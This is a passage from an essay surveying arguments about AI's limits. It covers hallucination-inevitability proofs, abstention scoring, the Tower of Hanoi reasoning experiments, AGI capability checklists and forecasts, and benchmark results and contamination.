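Sikka and Sikka also argue that a second agent can't reliably check the first one's work because checking would take at least as much computation, but a matrix product can be checked with less. To test whether A × B = C, one can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong C passes at most half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. For n = 1,000, those rounds take 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes a billion.

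They also discuss the travelling salesman problem. Without bounds or heuristics, confirming that a 20-city tour is the shortest would require comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. The team that solved the 85,900-city problem used bounds, and the theorem doesn't rule out an AI agent running the same software.

Sikka and Sikka suspect that their argument also applies to reasoning models, though they call this an intuition and plan to analyse it further. One of their reasons is that each pass still performs the same limited amount of computation, but this doesn't matter if the model can make enough passes. Their better reason is that the number of reasoning tokens a model may use is often far too small for the task. This limits what a given product can do at a given price, but developers can raise the token limit. They also accept that several models working together can do more than one.

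### The diagonal argument about hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucinating, whatever its architecture or training. They treat a model as a computable function that answers every question, and assume a function f that gives the one correct answer to each question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, however long it trains, it disagrees with f on at least one question.

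The proof uses diagonalisation, as the halting problem does. List all the models in some class, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and list all the questions. Then choose f so that it disagrees with the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
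| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Correct answer (f) | no | no | yes |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once. When answers can be any string, f can disagree on each question with all the models listed so far, so each model is wrong on every question from some point onwards. The function f is computable, so some machine can answer every question correctly.

The proof is valid, but it constructs f to contradict the models, much as the trap environment in the discussion of AIXI contradicts the agent. It doesn't show that models must be wrong about sharks, birthdays or anything else people ask about. Like the trap, the construction also works against people if their answers are computable. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it, but to support this they would need to show that some real subject matter behaves like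 f.

Papers on these limits list specific tasks on which models will fail, such as satisfiability (if P differs from NP) and deciding statements in a simple arithmetic, which provably takes doubly exponential time. Every feasible computer and every person also fails on these tasks when the inputs are long enough.

The reply *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) points out that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs that are extremely unlikely to come up. A model that was right about every prompt of up to a billion words and wrong about every longer one would hallucinate on infinitely many inputs without anyone noticing.

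More reasoning tokens don't get around the diagonal argument, because a model that reasons at length is still a computable function. Xu and colleagues think external tools and databases might, since these can supply information about f that isn't in the training examples. That is correct if the tool is chosen with f in mind, as an encyclopedia is chosen for questions about the world. But a model with a fixed calculator is also a computable function, so the same construction yields an f that the model and calculator together get wrong.

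### Declining to answer

A program can avoid making false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in the database, does well-formed sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues' formal definition would count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer, but they accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

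Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their explanation is statistical. Any model that generates statements can also serve as a classifier, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the classifier makes many mistakes, the generator must too:

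error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is at the probability used as the cut-off. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Base models usually have a small δ, since their training rewards accurate probabilities. They therefore make errors wherever the data contain no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

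Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by guessing, so it does better to abstain.

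A sceptic can fairly reply that the database program avoids errors because it is narrow. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Avoiding every error may therefore require giving up some generality. But general intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't require zero errors, since people also make false statements.

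### The Tower of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka also cite an experiment by researchers at Apple as evidence that reasoning models break down on complex problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

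The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The model had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move counted as failure.

With reasoning turned on, Claude was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped.

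*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen 2025), a comment written largely with the model Claude Opus, objects that the test did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to type out a long answer. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the cases with more than 12 disks. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short, and quotes one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

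This explanation doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues report. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. A model that abbreviates a correct solution omits moves at the end, but these models made illegal moves early on.

A constant error rate per move could explain part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.3% of the time would solve about 80% of five-disk puzzles, 17% of eight-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

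Lawsen made a stronger objection about another of the puzzles, River Crossing. The original version included some larger cases that had no solution, and scored the models as failing when they didn't solve them. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases too, but note that the models mostly fail with three pairs of passengers, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the standard program is probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out logical steps themselves. They compare their test to a mathematics exam that forbids software.

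A model's ability to write a famous program is poor evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar puzzle, but a model that can run programs doesn't need to list thousands of moves itself. People would also use a computer for that, and few could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

Sikka and Sikka say that the Tower of Hanoi requires exponential computation. This is true as the number of disks grows, but it doesn't explain why models failed at 255 moves. Each move is easy to work out, because the solution alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A transformer with chain of thought has the capacity to do this, so the failures reflect what these models had learned. The models date from early 2025, and later ones won't necessarily fail at the same sizes.

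### More steps, less parallelism

The perceptron's proven limit comes from a missing layer and the transformer's from too few sequential steps, so each proof suggests a repair. Chain of thought adds steps, but models can also gain them without writing anything, for example by passing their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses such models and cites a proof that these looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

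Extra steps can overcome the transformer's limits, but they make a model slower and more expensive to run, because steps that depend on each other can't run in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and that this parallelism makes training on a massive scale possible. A sceptic could argue that some task people manage would be too slow or expensive for a model to do this way, or that training won't find parameters that make good use of the extra steps. The expressivity theorems don't settle either question.

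## Lists of missing abilities and what follows from them

Most doubts about current AI systems rest on lists of obstacles rather than proofs. Like the "disabilities" Turing discussed, a list of present gaps can't show that no machine will ever fill them, but it might help estimate how far away AGI is. How much it helps depends on where the items come from and how they relate to each other.

### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

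*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by giving many different tests to large numbers of people. They used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who can repeat a long string of digits are also good at repeating it backwards, both tests probably draw on one underlying ability, working memory.

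Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth ten points. They count a system that scores all 100 points as AGI. To measure the abilities, they adapted tests designed for people so that a grader could give them to an AI system. For example, a system can earn points for memory storage by summarising the ending of a story that the user showed it the day before.

| Domain (10 points each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
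|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information briefly | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
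| Visual processing | Recognising images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, sums, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 improved most over GPT-4 in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, or any of the four points that the retrieval section gives for avoiding hallucinations.

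The framework consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, but two graders may arrive at different scores. The score excludes motor skills. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which is a higher standard than a college degree, so most well-educated adults would presumably score lower.

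GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published scores on this framework for later models. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the framework still showed only these two models on 19 August 2026.

### A system with no memory could score 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that, under equal weights, a system that is perfect in nine domains and scores zero in the tenth gets 90%. If the tenth is long-term memory storage, they say, the system would suffer from a kind of amnesia despite its high total. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. An average doesn't reflect that limit, because strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend reporting the ten separate scores as well as the total.

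Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat slowness and the inability to retain anything as equally serious, although a slow system can still learn from experience. He proposes weights that depend largely on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. In his illustrative set, reasoning counts for 14%, speed for 6% and memory storage for only 7%, so a system that was perfect except for having no memory storage would still score 93%. Under these weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 64%. Different weights can't fully solve the problem, because a zero in one domain can't lower the total by more than that domain's weight.

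Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the formula instead. For scores s₁ to s₁₀, he computes

AGI(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give weak domains more influence. For example, two domains scored at 90% and 10% average 50% for p = 1, 30% as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18% for p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's total from 58%, one point above the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

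These results depend on an arbitrary choice of what number to substitute for zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. One billionth would have given about 8%. He also notes that his totals resemble the models' results on hard reasoning benchmarks. But he uses a different benchmark for each of the two models, and percentages on unrelated scales can agree by chance.

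The formula is more useful for showing where an improvement would matter. If a successor to GPT-5 scored 30% on memory storage and matched GPT-5 on everything else, the average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

### Ten faculties from cognitive science

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ask in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* how close a system comes to having all the cognitive capabilities that people have. Their list, which draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models, also has ten items. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition,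 each require several of the basic faculties at once.

The two lists of ten differ a good deal. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and speed a tenth of the score each. Burnell and colleagues place mathematics under broader headings and measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They also include attention and metacognition, which have no domain of their own in the other list.

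Their evaluation protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using unpublished questions so that it can't have seen the answers in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

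Scoring each faculty separately shows weaknesses that a single total can hide. Burnell and colleagues think that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would qualify.

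So far the protocol is only a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These five faculties make up half the list and have the fewest good tests.

### Lists based on researchers' judgement

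Other lists start from what current systems do badly. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design for autonomous machines to address problems he considered unsolved, including how a machine can learn about the world mainly by observing it and how it can plan at several levels of detail. The design centres on a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the machine can choose between them. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) names him among the researchers who think that an intuitive grasp of the physical world may require fundamental advances.

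Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, surveyed the research literature and grouped the limitations they kept finding under five headings, with three gaps each:

| Heading | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Persistent state | Keeping memories, revising beliefs, maintaining hidden commitments |
| Goal-directed autonomy | Forming goals, planning, sticking to a goal |
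| Self-monitoring and control | Catching errors, judging confidence, declining to answer |
| Environment interaction | Modelling the world, using tools, responding to feedback |
| Learning and adaptation | Adjusting decisions, learning continually, updating facts safely |

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a shorter list: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its author thinks language models have made no progress on any of them.

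Lists of missing abilities can include problems that intelligence tests would miss because people hardly have them. For example, neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, much more than people do. But what goes on a list depends only on the judgement of the person who writes it, and another expert could easily produce a different one.

### Four questions about a list

The conclusions a list can support depend on whether each item is necessary, whether the items are jointly sufficient, whether they are independent, and whether testers can measure success.

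Hendrycks and colleagues define their score so that a system needs every domain to reach 100%, but general intelligence in the ordinary sense may not require them all. A blind person would lose at least 14 points, ten for visual processing and four for visual working memory, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense, and they think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines.

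Some of the gaps in Akinrele and colleagues' taxonomy are even more doubtful. They count the lack of self-generated goals as a gap, but a system that pursued only the goals people gave it could still perform every cognitive task that people can. They also object that current systems have no hidden internal state that lasts between interactions. Such a state is a mechanism rather than an ability, so a system that did the same job with written notes would still count as lacking it. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by describing what a system can do and leaving open how it does it.

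Sufficiency is harder to establish, because it requires showing that nothing is missing from the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the psychometric definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. It also notes that this breadth means covering many domains, not coping with new conditions. A system could therefore do well in all ten domains and still fail in conditions unlike those of the tests.

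Factor analysis finds abilities by comparing people who differ, so it would not detect an ability that all healthy adults share to the same degree. A list based on intelligence tests might well omit such an ability even if AI systems lacked it. The listed abilities also have to work together. Burnell and colleagues include two composite faculties for this reason, and some of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use combine several abilities, such as those needed to follow a film.

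Most lists include abilities that depend on one another. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Points lost for reasoning may therefore reflect poor vision. GPT-5 lost six points for visual processing, three for visual working memory and two for inductive reasoning, and better vision might recover some of each.

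One ability can also compensate for the lack of another. A model with a large working memory can reread a whole conversation, or an entire project that a user has pasted in, each time instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they require a lot of computation and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

Even the number of items on a list depends on how abilities are labeled. Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, means learning from few examples. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that the term may cover several different abilities, and asks whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours is the same skill as finding the rule in a puzzle from two examples. Conversely, storage and retrieval may be one item rather than two, since Reynolds describes them as parts of one broad ability in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll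 theory. If the score merged them into one domain and weighted all domains equally, GPT-5 would get 61%.

Measuring success requires a threshold as well as a test. For example, nobody can say whether a system has achieved "reliability" until someone chooses a required success rate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in about 90%.

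A single test may also overstate an ability. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning one day and 30% the next. One of his remedies is to repeat all ten tests under altered conditions and correlate the new scores with the old ones. A high correlation means the model is still strong and weak in roughly the same areas. But the correlation would be perfect even if every score fell by half, so graders would also have to check whether the scores themselves had dropped.

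### From a list to a forecast

Suppose that five obstacles stand between current systems and AGI, and that researchers have an 80% chance of overcoming each one within ten years. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of overcoming all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

If the obstacles will either all be overcome or all remain, perhaps because one discovery would remove them all, the chance of overcoming them all is 80%. People who agree about each obstacle can therefore disagree widely about how likely AGI is.

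The truth probably lies somewhere between these figures. Say the field has an even chance of a good decade, in which each obstacle has a 95% chance of falling, or a bad one, in which each has a 65% chance. The average for each obstacle is still 80%, and the chance of overcoming all five is

(0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

Anything that helps with every obstacle, such as faster computers or AI systems that speed up research, raises the chance of solving them all within the decade above 33%. In principle, the chance could also be lower. If a shortage of researchers always left exactly one obstacle unsolved, each could still have an 80% chance of being solved, but the chance of AGI within the decade would be zero.

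The result also depends on how finely someone divides the list. If each item has an independent 80% probability, Akinrele and colleagues' five headings give 33% and their fifteen gaps give 3.5%, although both describe the same shortcomings. A forecaster who splits an obstacle therefore has to assign higher probabilities to its parts. For example, if an obstacle with a probability of 80% is split into two equal, independent parts, each needs a probability of about 89%.

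*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes AGI as being as far away as the time it takes to solve each problem. If researchers work on all the problems at once, the one that takes longest determines the date. If a problem has the same chance of being solved in each year that it remains unsolved, and an 80% chance of being solved within ten years, it has an even chance of being solved within 4.3 years. With five such problems, if they are independent, there is an even chance that all will be solved within 12.7 years.

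*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, another forum post, suggests asking people to forecast capabilities such as continual learning and world models separately, instead of or as well as forecasting AGI as a whole. This would show where forecasters disagree, but they would also have to say how the outcomes depend on each other.

Khoja and Hiscott base a forecast on the gaps in GPT-5's scores, which they sort by what it would take to close them: ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of pretrained transformers. They expect ordinary work to close the gap in spatial memory, because GPT-4o scored 38.8% on a test of it and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. They think memory storage needs a breakthrough, and they don't think any gap is likely to need a paradigm shift.

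Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The high threshold removes part of the problem with equal weights, because a model above 95% has lost fewer than five points in total and so must have more than half marks in every domain, including memory.

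Extrapolating from past progress gives almost the same date. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 and came out 29 months later. At that rate, the next 38 points would take until about September 2028. But two models are poor evidence for a trend, and none of the 30 points came from memory storage, the gap whose timing Khoja and Hiscott find most uncertain. They describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, which is true if progress is measured in points, but half of the work may not be done.

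### An obstacle nobody listed

All the calculations for five obstacles assume that the list is complete. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it omits an obstacle, and that researchers would have a 50% chance of overcoming this one in time, whatever happened to the others. The chance that an omission blocks AGI is then 25%, so every figure falls by a quarter. The independent case drops from 33% to 25%, and the case where the obstacles stand or fall together drops from 80% to 60%. In general,

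P(AGI) = P(all listed obstacles fall) × P(no unlisted one remains, given that all the listed ones have fallen)

The second factor can't exceed 1, so accounting for an omitted obstacle never raises the forecast. It leaves the forecast unchanged if whatever removes the listed obstacles would also remove the omitted one. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely the list is to be missing something, and nobody has a good method for that. Some obstacles become visible only after others are gone. For example, nobody could test how machines cope with a month-long project while they still failed at tasks that take a minute. Even Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems unsure that he knows the full list, according to the post about him.

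A list that omits necessary obstacles can make AGI look too close, but an unnecessary item can make it look too remote. If one of the five obstacles turns out not to matter, the figure that assumes independence rises from 33% to 41%.

### The case for and against lists

Despite these difficulties, lists have an advantage over general scepticism because events can prove them wrong. If someone specifies a test for each ability, anyone can check later whether a system has it. Lists also help researchers decide what to work on. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, for instance, so further progress there would not have raised its score.

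A list can also show exactly where people disagree. The best systems of 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. LeCun's view suggests that scores will stay low until someone finds a new approach, whereas Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary engineering improved them significantly. Unlike an argument about whether AGI is possible, this disagreement can be tested, because scores over the next few years will be evidence for one side or the other.

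One argument against these lists is that human abilities are a questionable template. A list based on them can lead researchers to pursue abilities a machine doesn't need, and it leaves out abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their taxonomy, and they note that some can already perceive with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A list drawn from the failures of current systems has a different bias. It contains only the failures that people have noticed and thought worth recording, so it too could omit the ability that matters most.

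People who list missing abilities as obstacles to AGI also tend to assume that AGI is feasible. Van Rooij and her colleagues deny this, and although their proof has a gap, a list of abilities doesn't refute them. The existence argument answers them only partly, because it leaves open whether engineers can succeed in a reasonable time. Van Rooij quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that being possible in principle settles little. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a list as a plan with a completion date, though it gives no reason to think that any particular item is unachievable.

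## How items on earlier lists have fared

Sceptics have named enough tasks as beyond machines that others can check their record. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a recurring cycle in which a company releases a model, and someone, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then passes them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. In January 2020, for example, Marcus published a set of failures by the language model GPT-2.

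In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Marcus replied that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. When a model passes a test that earlier models failed, either it has gained the ability or the test measured it poorly. One way to find out is to write new problems of the same kind, because a model that has only learned the old test should do much worse on them.

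### Sums and pronouns

Besides their argument about meaning, Bender and Koller made a testable prediction. In 2020 they looked at how GPT-2 continued the prompt "Three plus five equals" and concluded, in a passage Guerzhoy quotes, that the problem is "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". A pure language model learns only from text, and they expected that without contact with the world it could not write accurately about it.

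OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference that July. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues report that when the prompt included solved examples, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit additions.

The original prompt was a weak test, because a model could memorise all 100 sums of two single digits. Three-digit sums are better evidence, because researchers searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of the ones in their test and found only 17. Some of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it had partly learned a procedure rather than memorised a table.

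Guerzhoy suggests that GPT-2 was too small, or that a model can learn something like a world model from text alone. By 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. The prediction about sums was therefore wrong, but Bender and Koller's argument about meaning doesn't depend on whether models get sums right.

The Winograd schema challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque hoped that nobody could answer such questions from statistics about which words occur together. In the first competition, in 2016, the best program scored 58%, and guessing would have scored about 45%.

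Three years later, in *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reported that a fine-tuned language model answered 90.1% of the standard set of 273 questions correctly. Some of the questions were easier than Levesque intended. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the word "predators" is associated with lions, so a model can answer correctly without using the rest of the sentence. The team therefore wrote about 44,000 new problems and filtered out many that a model could answer from such associations. Their best model scored 79.1% on these, compared with 94% for people.

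So part of the 90% came from shortcuts. But 79.1% is still far above the 50% that guessing would give, and in 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which Marcus co-wrote, accepts that machines have passed the test but not that they have common sense.

### Tests designed to resist memorisation

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since added two harder versions:

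| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 0% in 2020; GPT-4o, 5% in 2024 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Language models without reasoning, 0%; reasoning models, single figures | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% by February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% in July 2026; GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% in September |

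ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes. People can solve all of the games.

The two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a game. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all models alike so that people can compare them. It scored 99.9% with a harness that lets it preserve its internal state and adapts context management to the model. With that second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

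The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with other models. The higher one is better for judging whether any AI system can do the task, provided the harness doesn't contain hints about the games, because memory management is a legitimate part of a system. The 37-point gap also suggests that much of what Astra lacked under the standard harness was a good way to keep track of what it had found out.

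In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at launch was about 5% and that Astra scored 97.6%. Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

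The two scores are for slightly different tests. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update in June dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. These changes explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the others.

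### What an audit found in SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model must fix code in response to real bug reports from public software projects, and the projects' own automated tests check the fix. When the benchmark came out in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of its 2,294 problems. According to Landgrebe and Smith, leading models later scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

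In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that the solutions were in the training data.

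Landgrebe and Smith use both findings to argue that the scores are unreliable. They are right, but leaked solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct code lower it. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. If nobody could pass those by writing correct code, a perfect programmer with no access to the official solutions would score about 84%. A score of 80% could therefore come from a very good programmer or from a mediocre one who had memorized some of the solutions.

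SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, is designed to keep its problems from leaking into training data. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn against attributing the whole gap to leaks, because the newer test also has longer and harder tasks.

In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked models to guess what it said. Some commercial models could do so, which is hard to explain unless they had already seen the question. A review of 55 studies concluded that no existing method detects such contamination reliably in all circumstances. So nobody can safely assume that a high score on a public test is free of contamination, although many such scores may be.

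Developers can also optimise for a measure without any leak. On Chatbot Arena, people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company enters ten equally good versions and chance shifts each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

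### Results that leaks can't explain

A solution to an open problem can't leak into a model's training data, because nobody has it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP would be much stronger examples. If these proofs survive examination, the companies' models have done mathematics that no person had managed.

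These results show what models can do at their best but not how often they succeed, because companies usually announce only the problems their models solve. Benchmarks with a fixed set of problems complement these results by measuring a success rate.

Tests with unpublished questions fall in between. Leaks are less likely to explain Astra's FrontierMath score than a score on SWE-bench Verified, but they remain possible because OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for scoring, but developers can practise on its public games and invent similar ones. Such practice doesn't give a model the answers, but it may produce a skill that works only on games of this type.

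Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests with data that developers haven't seen and testers keep renewing. ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a test, and models' scores on it rose from 0.5% to at least 62.7% in six months. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that its games are too simple to count as the open-ended environments they mean. Diario TI notes that the games are deterministic and have clear boundaries and fixed goals, and that ARC Prize itself doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

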